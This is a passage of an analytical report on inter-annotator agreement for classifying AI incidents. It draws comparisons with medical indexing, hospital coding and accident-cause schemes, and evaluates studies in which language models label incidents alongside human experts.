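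Confidence intervals for an agreement coefficient have to be based on the number of incidents rather than the number of ratings. The MIT pilot has 100 severity ratings because annotators rated ten types of harm for each of ten incidents. One confusing report can affect all ten of its ratings, so the 100 ratings contain less information than ratings of 100 separate incidents would. A bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly drawing whole incidents at random, with replacement, and recalculating the coefficient. It also avoids the variance formula that several software packages use for Fleiss' kappa, which Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows is not valid for confidence intervals.

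### Do the usual thresholds make sense?

Many studies interpret kappa using bands that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above 0.80. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary.

The verbal label also depends on which coefficient a study uses. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, the same decisions gave a kappa of 0.63, which would count as "substantial" agreement, and an AC1 of 0.885, which would count as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke reject using these bands for AC1. Small samples also make the label uncertain, since the interval for a kappa of 0.80 on ten records runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

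Klaus Krippendorff sets stricter thresholds, reserving firm conclusions for an alpha above 0.80 and allowing tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Their alpha for the causes of child-related AI incidents was 0.67, so they treated all their findings about those causes as provisional. Bayerl and Paul's *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* mentions a common rule of 80% raw agreement or a kappa of 0.67, and calls by other researchers for 0.80 to 0.90.

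These thresholds discourage researchers from drawing strong conclusions from unreliable labels. But there is no important difference between scores of 0.66 and 0.68, and an estimate from 150 incidents is too imprecise to tell them apart. The level of agreement needed also depends on how the database is used, since people browsing it can tolerate more misfiled records than people comparing totals. Designers would do better to decide what each count is for and how much disagreement is acceptable for that use.

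### Agreement without accuracy

Annotators who agree may still be making the same mistake, as Iivonen points out. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

The rate at which two annotators agree limits their average accuracy. If each record has one correct category and they agree on 90% of the records, at most one of them is right about each of the others, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. It could be far lower, because they can agree on a wrong label.

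Analysts need a standard for comparison to measure an annotator's accuracy. They can then calculate sensitivity, the share of true members of a category that the annotator finds, and specificity, the share of non-members the annotator leaves out. The standard is usually a consensus label, which the annotators settle on after discussing their disagreements. If both annotators wrongly count stopped payments as money lost, they have no disagreement to discuss, and the mistake becomes part of the standard. Someone with better evidence, such as a court judgment or the bank's own records, could check a sample of the labels they agreed on.

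Mengesha and colleagues treat agreement between people as the upper limit for agreement between people and a language model. James cites work that argues against a hard limit, because a model could match the consensus of several careful annotators more closely than any two of them match each other. Unusually high agreement also needs checking. Mengesha and colleagues did not rely on one rater's perfect agreement with the model on one measure, because the rater might have seen the model's labels.

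### Random slips and different readings of a rule

Bayerl and Paul list several causes of disagreement, including lapses of attention, misread instructions, personal biases and different interpretations. Kappa doesn't distinguish between them. In the election example, each annotator said yes to five incidents that the other rejected, so both counted seven. If annotator A had said yes to all ten disputed incidents, A would have counted 12 election harms and B two. Percent agreement would still be 90%, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.26, because annotators who use a category at different rates are expected to agree less often by chance.

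If the ten disagreements were random slips, each equally likely to go in either direction, a 10–0 split would happen in about one study in 500. Such a split therefore suggests that A reads the rule more broadly than B. An even split is harder to interpret, because one annotator might include satirical videos while the other includes local referendums, and the two differences could cancel out.

Ordered scales have a similar problem. If one annotator rates four incidents 1, 2, 3 and 4 for severity and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, they never agree, yet their ratings correlate perfectly and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. In *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, Stemler (2004) distinguishes consensus, which means giving the same ratings, from consistency. These annotators rank the incidents identically but would report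 different numbers of severe ones.

Researchers can look for slips by asking annotators to label some of the records again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier labels. Slips will tend to fall on different records the second time, while a particular reading of a rule will tend to produce the same labels. The MIT pilot similarly ran each language model three times on every incident. When two annotators still disagree about a record, each can point to the source sentence and codebook rule that led to their label. If one of them overlooked the sentence the other relied on, the disagreement came from a slip. If both relied on the same sentence and the same rule, the rule can probably be read in two ways.

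## How consistently do people classify in libraries, medicine and accident investigation?

Bibliographic databases sometimes index the same article twice by mistake. Researchers can use these duplicates to measure agreement under ordinary conditions, because the indexers didn't know anyone would compare their work. In medicine and accident investigation, researchers have run tests in which several people label the same cases. This resembles labelling AI incidents, since each person reads someone else's account of an event and picks categories from a fixed list.

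### Short lists of visible facts

MEDLINE is the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical articles. For most of its history, human indexers read each article and chose headings from a vocabulary that had grown to 27,455 by 2015. They also had to consider a short list of checktags, which record routine facts such as the species, sex and age group studied. In 1983, Funk and Reid compared the labels on 760 articles that MEDLINE had indexed twice, and *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reprints their results. *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO* (Leininger, 2000) makes the same comparison for 60 records that a psychology database's staff had accidentally processed twice. The figures below use Hooper's measure, the shared terms as a percentage of all the distinct terms.

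| Type of label | MEDLINE | PsycINFO |
|---|---|---|
| Checktags | 74.7% | 66.2% |
| Places | 56.6% | No figure |
| All terms | 55.4% | 49.0% |
| Headings other than checktags and places | 48.2% | No figure |
| Classification codes | No figure | 44.2% |
| Terms marked as major | No figure | 43.2% |

Checktags were indexed most consistently in both databases. Articles usually state the facts that checktags record, and a short compulsory list makes them hard to overlook. For an ordinary heading, an indexer has to notice a topic, decide that it matters enough to record, and find the right term among thousands. Two indexers can diverge at any of these steps. But some of the checktags' advantage may be due to chance agreement, which Hooper's measure doesn't correct for. Two indexers would often agree on a common tag such as "Humans" even if they assigned it to every article without reading any.

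A fixed list isn't enough to produce agreement. PsycINFO's classification codes also come from a fixed list, yet agreement between the two indexers was only 44%. Rolling's measure gives 45%. The two measures differ only when labels partly overlap, so their closeness suggests that most records had a single code. The indexers probably had to fit a whole article into one subject area, as the librarian has to find one shelf for a book about Balinese masks.

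Hospital injury records show a similar contrast between visible and hidden facts. Hospitals describe injuries with ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* (Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 studies of these codes, nine of which reported Cohen's kappa. The mean kappa across injury types was 0.67, with transport injuries highest at 0.93 and self-harm lowest at 0.48. A coder can usually tell from the notes that a car hit a cyclist, but whether someone took an overdose deliberately depends on what the patient intended and was willing to tell the doctor.

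Abuse is a partial exception. It often depends on hidden facts too, but one study found a kappa of 0.82 and another found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. With so few studies of each injury type, the ranking could easily change.

### Central topics, extra terms and finer categories

Funk and Reid found that MEDLINE's indexers agreed more about an article's central topics than about its peripheral ones. Leininger didn't find this pattern in PsycINFO, where indexers mark the most important terms as major. Agreement on major terms was only 43% when both indexers had to choose the same term and mark it as major. When Leininger also counted terms that one indexer marked as major and the other used without marking, agreement rose to 49%, about the same as for all terms. Asking annotators to record only an incident's main harm could therefore reduce agreement, because they would also have to agree on which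 harm is the main one.

Indexers also differ in how many terms they assign. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, compared two organisations that had indexed the same documents with the same thesaurus. Agreement was 24% in one sample and 45% in the other. They attributed the disagreements to differences in policy, choice of concepts and number of terms, and to a very specific vocabulary. The number of terms alone can greatly reduce measured agreement. If one indexer assigns four terms and another assigns the same four plus eight more, Hooper's measure gives 33%.

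Using more terms doesn't always reduce agreement, however. In *Inter-indexer consistency in graphic materials indexing at the National Library of Wales* (Vaughan Hughes and Rafferty, 2011), several indexers described the same images. Agreement ranged from 10.8% to 48.0%, and it tended to be higher when indexers used more terms. The study was small, but one plausible explanation for the pattern is that indexers who each pick more terms from a limited set of suitable ones overlap more by chance. If eight terms suit an image equally well, two indexers who each pick two at random will average 18% on Hooper's measure, while two who each pick six will average 61%. Extra terms probably reduce agreement mainly when indexers differ in how many they add, or when the additions are much less obvious than the first few.

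Finer categories reduce agreement more predictably. Three safety studies each measured agreement on broad and finer categories, using the same people and cases for both.

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of serious incidents in Australian health services. Two researchers classified 20 together for practice and then another 40 independently. The broad categories included falls, medication and clinical processes, and the next level described what had gone wrong. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) classified problems that patients at a London hospital described in complaints. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013), 125 safety professionals classified the causes of accidents. HFACS has 19 categories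 in four tiers: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation.

| Study | Cases | Measure | Broad categories | Finer categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowditch and colleagues | 40 investigations | Cohen's kappa | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Van Dael and colleagues | 108 events in complaints | Gwet's AC1 | 0.69 (3 categories) | 0.55 (7 categories) |
| Ergai | 95 statements of causes | Fleiss' kappa | 0.79 (4 tiers) | 0.67 (19 categories) |

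Merging categories cannot reduce percent agreement, because it can only turn disagreements into matches. Kappa and AC1 also correct for chance agreement, which is more likely with a short list, so a rise in either is more informative. Comparisons between rows are much less reliable, because AC1 can be far higher than kappa for the same labels and the participants were prepared differently. Ergai's participants had just finished a two-day course, while the Australian researchers had practised on cases from the same set.

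### Are causes harder to classify than events?

Agreement in Ergai's results varied widely by type of cause. Kappa was 0.82 for the physical environment, which covers visible conditions such as the weather, but only 0.46 for decision errors and 0.56 for skill-based errors. Participants often confused the last two. For one statement, 66% chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error. To tell them apart, a coder has to know whether the person chose the wrong action or slipped while attempting the right one, which an accident report may not show.

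Ergai made the task easier in some ways. Each statement already described a cause, so participants didn't have to find the causes in a report, and Ergai had reworded statements that confused people in a pilot. Annotators who start with a news article have to find the relevant facts before they can label them.

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) found that participants who repeated a classification task two weeks later agreed with their own earlier answers only slightly more than with other people's. Many participants were probably unsure and chose differently the second time. If most disagreements had arisen because people consistently read the categories in different ways, participants should have matched their own earlier answers much more often.

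In the Dutch study *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* (Gaal, Verstappen and colleagues, 2011), three reviewers independently read the medical records of 50 patients. Their kappa was 0.58 for whether a preventable incident had occurred, 0.64 for its type, 0.63 for the severity of harm and 0.74 for its cause. They agreed more on causes than on events, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.74 could easily be chance. The full study found 211 incidents among 1,000 patients, so a sample of 50 would contain only about ten.

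Researchers who study surgical deaths have also classified causes with good agreement. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* tested a short list of errors in communication and teamwork, decision-making, situational awareness and leadership. In 430 cases, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 for the individual items, including 0.85 for decision-making, and was 0.69 for agreement across all four.

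So causes aren't always harder to classify than events. The evidence better supports a distinction between facts that the source states and facts that the annotator has to infer. "The runway was icy" describes a cause, but it takes less inference than "the patient meant to harm himself", which describes part of an event. Short lists with few overlapping categories can also make inferred causes manageable, as the surgical tool suggests.

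Researchers may still measure agreement only on the easier facet. Bowditch and colleagues reported kappa for the type of incident, but only one researcher classified the contributing factors in each investigation. The team discussed doubtful cases every week and kept an updated codebook, which probably helped. But their main finding, that 47% of the contributing factors concerned people rather than other parts of the health system, depends on labels for which they have no agreement figure.

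### The dispute over HFACS

Specialists who have read the same HFACS studies disagree about whether the scheme is reliable. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to *Aerospace Medicine and Human Performance* that eight of the 14 hadn't specifically examined reliability. By his count, five of the six that had tested agreement between raters found HFACS unreliable.

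Much of the dispute concerns a military version that adds 147 detailed codes. O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, asked 123 naval aviators to apply it to one of two aircraft accidents. They had 25 hours of teaching on human factors and aviation medicine, including two hours of practice with the codes. O'Connor calculated an agreement coefficient for each code and set a threshold of 0.6, which requires about 89% of raters to give the same yes-or-no answer.

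In the two accidents, 72% and 88% of the codes that most aviators rejected passed the threshold, compared with none of the codes that most aviators selected. The aviators agreed that dozens of irrelevant codes didn't apply, but they agreed much less on what had caused each accident. An average over all 147 codes would hide this difference.

Two human factors specialists had settled on 21 codes for one accident and 26 for the other. The aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six of the 21 codes and nine of the 26. If the specialists were right, the aviators' answers could have given a misleading picture of the causes.

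Shappell, who developed HFACS with Wiegmann, replied to Burnham that the detailed codes aren't part of the original scheme. He also blamed low scores on poor training, small numbers of accidents, and tests that required people to find the causes before classifying them. The Air Force had already stopped using the military version for its Class C and D ground accidents in October 2015, and Burnham attributed this to the version's unreliability. Shappell thought reducing the number of codes would have been wiser.

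The detailed codes can't explain all the poor results. In a 2011 study that Ergai describes, Olsen asked three specialists and four air traffic controllers to apply the original 19 categories to causes already identified in 14 incident reports. Agreement was about 35% in each group. Training may explain part of the gap with Ergai's 69%, because Olsen's participants taught themselves from a workbook. The two studies also used different material, and Ergai's had far more participants.

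HFACS can probably produce usable counts for its four tiers when trained people receive clear statements of causes. The evidence is mixed for its 19 categories and weak for the 147 codes. Most of the favourable evidence comes from people close to the scheme. Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers, and HFACS Inc. provided the training. The results may still be right, but a test by people with no stake in the scheme would be more convincing.

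### When coders agree but the count is wrong

Hospital coders can miss many cases of an injury even when they agree fairly well. Paleczny and colleagues found that ICD-10 injury codes, mostly judged against a review of the patient's chart, had an average sensitivity of 61.6%, which means coders missed more than a third of the true cases. The average specificity was 91.6%, so coders rarely recorded a type of injury that the patient didn't have.

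Codes for self-harm had a sensitivity of only 35.5%, so a count based on them would miss nearly two-thirds of cases. Codes for abuse had a kappa of 0.82 in one study, but their average sensitivity across studies was 55.6%. Coders can agree with each other and still miss cases, perhaps because the notes don't mention the abuse or because the coders share a habit of using a vaguer code.

The same event can also be classified differently depending on who reports it. Van Dael and colleagues found 446 events that both a patient and a member of staff had reported. Patients described more harm than staff did in 60% of them. Patients reported 78 of the events as causing major harm or death, and staff reported 69% of those as near misses or as causing little or no harm.

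A company's statement and a victim's lawsuit could describe the same AI incident differently. An agreement study should therefore give all annotators the same documents, and the codebook should specify what to do when the documents conflict.

### MEDLINE's move to automatic indexing

Software began suggesting headings to MEDLINE's indexers in 2002. Mork and colleagues found that, in the year to November 2014, the suggestions agreed with the indexers' choices on 62% of checktags but only 35% of other headings, excluding places. In journals that the library had selected because the software did well on them, the figures were 71% and 49%, close to those for two human indexers in 1983. But the agreement came partly from indexers accepting what the software proposed, because they could see its suggestions and, in the selected journals, started from its labels and corrected them.

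The National Library of Medicine automated indexing for all MEDLINE journals in April 2022, though people still checked some records, such as those on genes and proteins. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) reports that human indexing had often taken a month or more per article, while the software could finish within a day. Unlike the human indexers, the software didn't read the full text.

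*Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) examined 711 records that software had indexed without human review in early 2023. Two librarians read each title and abstract and listed the main concepts before looking at the software's headings. They found problems in 47% of the records. In 43% an important concept was missing altogether, and in about 10% the software had used a broad heading where a more precise one existed.

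The software made some mistakes that a human reader would be unlikely to make. It gave the heading for copper to an article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition abbreviated "CU". It also labelled a study of undernourished older people in Ethiopia as about newborns, probably because most earlier articles on undernutrition there concerned infants. In the same way, software that labels new incidents partly by their resemblance to old ones may file an unusual case under whichever category was common before. This could make a time series look more stable than it should.

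The librarians didn't assess any human-indexed records, so we can't tell from the 47% how much worse the software is than people. Funk and Reid's indexers agreed on fewer than half of their ordinary headings, so the librarians would probably have found gaps in human work too. The librarians weren't trained indexers, and they didn't check whether the two people assessing a record had listed the same concepts. Labels from the era of human indexing could also be wrong. *Correcting duplicate publications* examined 549 cases that MEDLINE had tagged as duplicate publications by January 2013 and found that 35% weren't duplicates.

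Wilson tested a narrower kind of error by checking all 1,705 records that the software had indexed under *Malus*, the genus of apple trees. The software had wrongly applied the heading to 135 of them (7.9%). Most of these used "apple" in a figure of speech, such as "bad apples", and 23 referred to the company Apple. Wilson chose the word because it has many other meanings, so the error rate for a typical heading could be quite different.

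In April 2024 the library replaced the software with a machine-learning model trained on earlier records. The model had indexed 82 of Wilson's records, all of them correctly. If its error rate were 5%, roughly the rate for articles published in 2023 and 2024, the chance of finding no errors in 82 records would be about 1.5%. The model is probably better than the old software at recognising when "apple" doesn't mean the fruit. Wilson couldn't tell whether it also misses fewer articles about real apples, because the search retrieved only records that already had the heading.

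## How consistently do people and language models classify AI incidents?

Published kappas for agreement between people classifying AI incidents and failures range from 0.31 to 1.00 (perfect agreement), depending mostly on what people had to decide and what they read beforehand. Language models have scored about as well as people in several tests, but the tests were small and some had setups that favoured the models. The table also includes *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people and GPT-5 could tell which AIID incidents happened at work.

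| Study | What annotators labelled | Measure | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of ten types of harm, 10 incidents | Weighted kappa | 0.31 | Above 0.31 for several models |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | EU AI Act risk level, 10 incidents | Weighted kappa | 0.56 | Below 0 for four of eight models; at least 0.56 for the best one after a prompt revision |
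| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether records match a question about autonomous vehicles | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether records match a question about chatbots and self-harm | Kappa | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | All fields of a security scheme, 5 incidents | Jaccard index | 0.71 | About 0.55 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether an incident happened at work, 100 incidents | Kappa | 0.79 | 0.66, then 0.85 after a prompt revision |
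| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Cause of a service failure, 31 failures | Kappa | 0.89 | Not tested |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | Class of failure, 20 incidents | Kappa | 1.00 | Not tested |

### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker relies on a language model to classify incidents, so in June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot comparing models with experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports on ten AIID incidents, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside information. They classified each incident under five schemes: the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU AI Act, the MIT causal taxonomy, the seven MIT domains and the 24 subdomains. They then discussed their disagreements to produce consensus labels.

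Eight models classified the same incidents: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B; OpenAI's GPT 5.2; and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. The Initiative measured how well each model agreed with the consensus labels and compared that with how well the two reviewers had agreed before their discussion.

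With the original prompt, every model clearly exceeded the reviewers' agreement on causes. On domains, most models came close to the reviewers' agreement, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it. On subdomains, the models that fell short were about one incident below the reviewers. On severity, Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the reviewers' 0.31 by the widest margins.

The models did much worse on the EU AI Act levels. Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2 and both Google models had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The Initiative then had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The Initiative tested each clarification separately and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt scored highest and matched or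 exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five schemes.

Over three runs on every incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69% of the time, averaged over the five schemes.

### Did the models match the experts?

The pilot is too small to establish the Initiative's conclusion that the models' accuracy is comparable to the human baseline and that they are a viable way to expand the tracker. If a model matched the consensus on eight of ten incidents, its long-run agreement rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Four of the seven domains had only one incident each, and ten incidents can cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains. The tracker applies these domains and subdomains to 1,600 incidents.

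The revised prompt also had an advantage, because Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing the models' errors on the same ten incidents. Even without that advantage, trying several prompts and keeping the best one raises the score. If a model using a given prompt matches the consensus 60% of the time in the long run, it has a 17% chance of matching it on at least eight of ten incidents. If someone tries six such prompts, the chance that at least one reaches eight could be as high as 67%. The Initiative recognises the problem and plans to confirm the result on incidents that were not used in the revision.

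The two agreement scores also measure different things. The Initiative compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus, which is easier to match if discussion removes some of the reviewers' mistakes. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they rarely make the same mistake, they will agree on about 64% of incidents. A model that is right 70% of the time will agree with a correct consensus on 70%, so it will score higher than the reviewers although it is less accurate than either of them. Mistakes in the consensus would lower the model's score and could offset some of this advantage. It would be fairer to compare the models' scores with that of a third expert who took no part in the discussion.

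Labels that beat a weak baseline may also still not be good enough to use. When reviewers agree at only 0.31 on severity, replacing one of them might have changed the consensus labels considerably. The Initiative mentions vague severity levels, missing facts in the reports and differences in experience as possible causes of the low score. A model that agrees with reviewers as poorly as they agree with each other would be cheaper, but a chart of severe harms based on its ratings would be no more trustworthy.

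A model that agrees with a person as well as two people agree with each other may still be failing on easier cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, tested a model on a choice between four outcomes. Kappa was 0.52 between the model and a person and 0.54 between two people. But on the responses where both people chose the same label, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the four outcomes were reduced to two, it matched them 85.2% of the time. The MIT pilot would be more informative if it reported separately on the incidents where the reviewers initially agreed.

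The pilot gives fairly good evidence that the original EU AI Act prompt was unclear, since models from three companies had trouble with it. A larger study has not appeared yet. The *Harm Taxonomy* page says that the tracker's agreement with expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts, and describes the supporting article as forthcoming.

### Two fairer tests and a spot check

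Mengesha and colleagues avoided the problem with the consensus by comparing the model with each human rater individually. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and fairly old model, and ran it once. The table shows that, on both questions, the model agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other. This can happen if the model makes fewer careless mistakes than the people do.

The result is weaker when the question is split into its two parts: whether the right kind of person or system was involved, and whether the harm occurred. For autonomous vehicles, people agreed well with each other on whether the harm occurred (0.80), but the model agreed with them much less (0.51). The prompt may explain part of this gap, because it told the model to answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt. Confusing those two answers lowers agreement on the separate parts but doesn't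 affect the final decision, since neither counts as a full match.

If the 0.81 for chatbots includes the rater who may have seen the model's labels, leaving that rater out would lower it to about 0.75, still above the 0.68 between people. Because each question had only three or four raters, Mengesha and colleagues describe the exercise as a sanity check and not as proof that the model matches people.

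De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used a larger sample and asked a simpler question, whether an incident had happened at work. Two researchers independently labeled 100 incidents, then agreed on consensus labels. GPT-5 initially agreed with the consensus less than the researchers had agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.66. After the team added rules to the prompt to prevent the mistakes it had made, its kappa on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.85.

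GPT-5 classified 22.7% of incidents in the full database as workplace incidents. If the sample had a similar share, the researchers disagreed with each other on about seven incidents, and the model disagreed with the consensus on about 12 before the revision and five afterwards. The model's apparent lead is therefore about two incidents in 100, which could easily be due to chance or to tuning the prompt on the same cases. But the human kappa of 0.79 suggests that people can answer a narrow yes-or-no question about AIID incidents fairly consistently.

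The same project also included two harder tasks, identifying which work tasks the AI had performed and deciding whether its traits, such as being too imaginative, had helped cause the incident. For these, the researchers judged the model's answers instead of writing their own. Kappa between the model and the researchers reached 0.97 on the first task after a prompt revision and 0.90 on the second. These scores are hard to compare with the others because people who see a plausible answer may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. The paper's main finding, that 83% of workplace incidents arose from AI whose traits workers didn't want, depends on the second task.

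In April 2025, Mylius reported informal spot checks of the severity ratings in an early version of the MIT tracker. On the five-level scale, roughly 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from what a person would give. A few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Ratings differed from a person's more often for harms that depend on interpretation than for harms that can be counted, such as deaths or financial losses. Mylius had also found that commentary in news articles contributed to wrong ratings, so the tool first listed the reported harms and then rated them without seeing the articles. The spot checks give at best a rough idea of the error rate, because Mylius doesn't say how many incidents were checked and two experts in the later pilot often disagreed on severity.

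### When a reviewer overruled three models

The largest test came in August 2026, after the MIT pilot. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) wanted to compare incident data with a list of security risks that OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, compiles from expert votes. They had three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) sort thousands of records into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. Most of the records describe software vulnerabilities, and only 342 of the 6,639 labelled records come from AIAAIC's collection of harms.

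One reviewer then labelled 1,200 records from their text alone, looked at the models' votes, and chose a final label. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final label differed on 553 records, or 46%. The reviewer therefore switched to the models' answer on at least about 350 records. Some of those changes may have corrected a human mistake, and others may have been undue deference to three models that agreed. Without a second reviewer, we can't tell how many there were of each. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation.

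Precision is the share of records filed under a category that belong there. It ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that some AI systems search. Precision was 31% for the exposure of hidden instructions, partly because attackers often use prompt injection to expose them. An incident can fit both categories because one describes the method and the other the result, and a better model wouldn't remove that overlap. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge similar overlap among misinformation, weaponised AI and attacks using images or audio, since a political deepfake fits all three.

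They also classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, and reproduced only 26% of the labels. These results are much worse than the MIT pilot's, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. The security list has 20 categories with technical boundaries, and the models were older. Lambros and Wilson also drew the 1,200 records from cases where the models agreed, partly agreed and completely disagreed, so the 46% figure may not apply to the whole collection. They measured precision only on the security records, so the study provides little evidence of how well the models classify news reports of harm.

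### Why two studies report near-perfect agreement

The kappa of 0.89 in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* comes from engineers classifying failures of an AI service their company runs. They chose among four causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. They had internal logs and written investigations of each failure, while AIID's annotators usually have only news articles. Before the main work, two engineers labelled about a fifth of the failures with a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules.

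The rulebook also required annotators to label an incident with several causes by whichever cause the incident summary mentioned first. Two engineers can apply this rule almost mechanically, but the label depends on how somebody wrote the summary. The study shows that people can classify technical causes consistently when they know the system, have good records and choose from a short list, but it doesn't suggest that outsiders could do the same from press coverage.

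The paper reports raw agreement of about 90%, which is slightly too low for its reported kappa of 0.89. About 60% of the failures had the same cause, so chance agreement was at least 42%. Agreement on 29 of the 31 failures (94%) would give the reported kappa.

*Evaluation Blindness* covers a wider range of events, including invented legal citations and a self-driving car's error. Its author, Priyanka Bajaj, defined six classes of failure and labelled 50 incidents. An engineer at Meta, whose research the paper cites, then labelled 20 of them without seeing Bajaj's labels. The engineer worked from the class definitions and Bajaj's incident descriptions, which was an easier task than AIID's annotators have.

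The descriptions probably made the classes easy to recognise. Bajaj also wrote a program that scores each description for keywords associated with each class, and it reproduced 49 of the 50 labels. Bajaj developed the keywords on the same incidents, so this doesn't show that the program would work on new ones, but it does show that the wording alone was nearly enough to identify the class. The class is unlikely to be as easy to identify from a newspaper article written by someone who has never seen the scheme.

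The engineer found four of the 20 incidents ambiguous but still chose the same classes as Bajaj. For example, when a model invented legal advice or citations, both classified the incident by its legal consequences, though its mechanism belonged to another class. The agreement is encouraging, but two specialists may share habits that other annotators lack. A better test would be to have several outsiders classify the incidents from the original court documents and news reports.

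Differences in background seemed to affect agreement in a study by Bieringer and colleagues. Three designers of the study's classification scheme labelled five incidents, after two of them had tried it on 16 others and rewritten some of the questions. Overlap between their answers ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less experience than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could happen to other AI systems. ChatGPT's overlap with them was about 0.55, in a test that probably dates from 2024 or early 2025. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only assist human annotators. That was reasonable at the time, but five incidents and one early model aren't much evidence about what current models can do.

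### Labels without a published agreement figure

The AI Incident Database (AIID) may hold the best existing material for an agreement study. CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating. According to AIID, two annotators classified every incident independently, colleagues reviewed the labels, and someone checked a random selection before publication. CSET doesn't appear to have published how often the two annotators agreed.

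Someone could probably still calculate the agreement between annotators. The AI Incident Database has separate pages for individual annotators' versions of the taxonomy, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which suggests that it kept each person's labels. With 300 incidents, a kappa of 0.80 for a category that covers half of them would have a confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.87, far narrower than any the MIT pilot could provide. The result would be less useful if annotators changed their stored labels during the review.

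Agreement figures for each field could also expose mistakes in the codebook. One field records whether developers or researchers tested a system in operational conditions. In the definition on the AI Incident Database's annotator pages, one sentence makes the answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, and another makes it "no". The "yes" sentence looks like an accidental copy from the previous field. Annotators who noticed the mistake would answer differently from those who followed that sentence literally.

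The OECD's monitor, AIM, has far more entries, but there is even less published evidence about their labels. The OECD's accuracy figures cover only how well the model it used before November 2024 detected incidents. No comparable figures appear to exist for later models, for distinguishing incidents from hazards, or for the type and severity of harm that the monitor assigns to each event.

### How language models go wrong

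People who classify incidents separately tend to make at least some different mistakes, so comparing their labels reveals many of them. This check is less useful for language models because they share mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, and all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But models learn from much of the same text, and here they also read the same reports and follow the same prompt. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer rejected the consensus of three models from three companies on nearly half of the records, which would be very unlikely if the models' mistakes were independent and the reviewer was usually right.

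The OECD's majority vote among an event's articles has the same weakness. The vote will usually correct the model's occasional error on a single article. But if the model consistently applies the wrong distinction between incidents and hazards, it will probably mislabel most of the articles in the same way, and the majority label will be wrong too.

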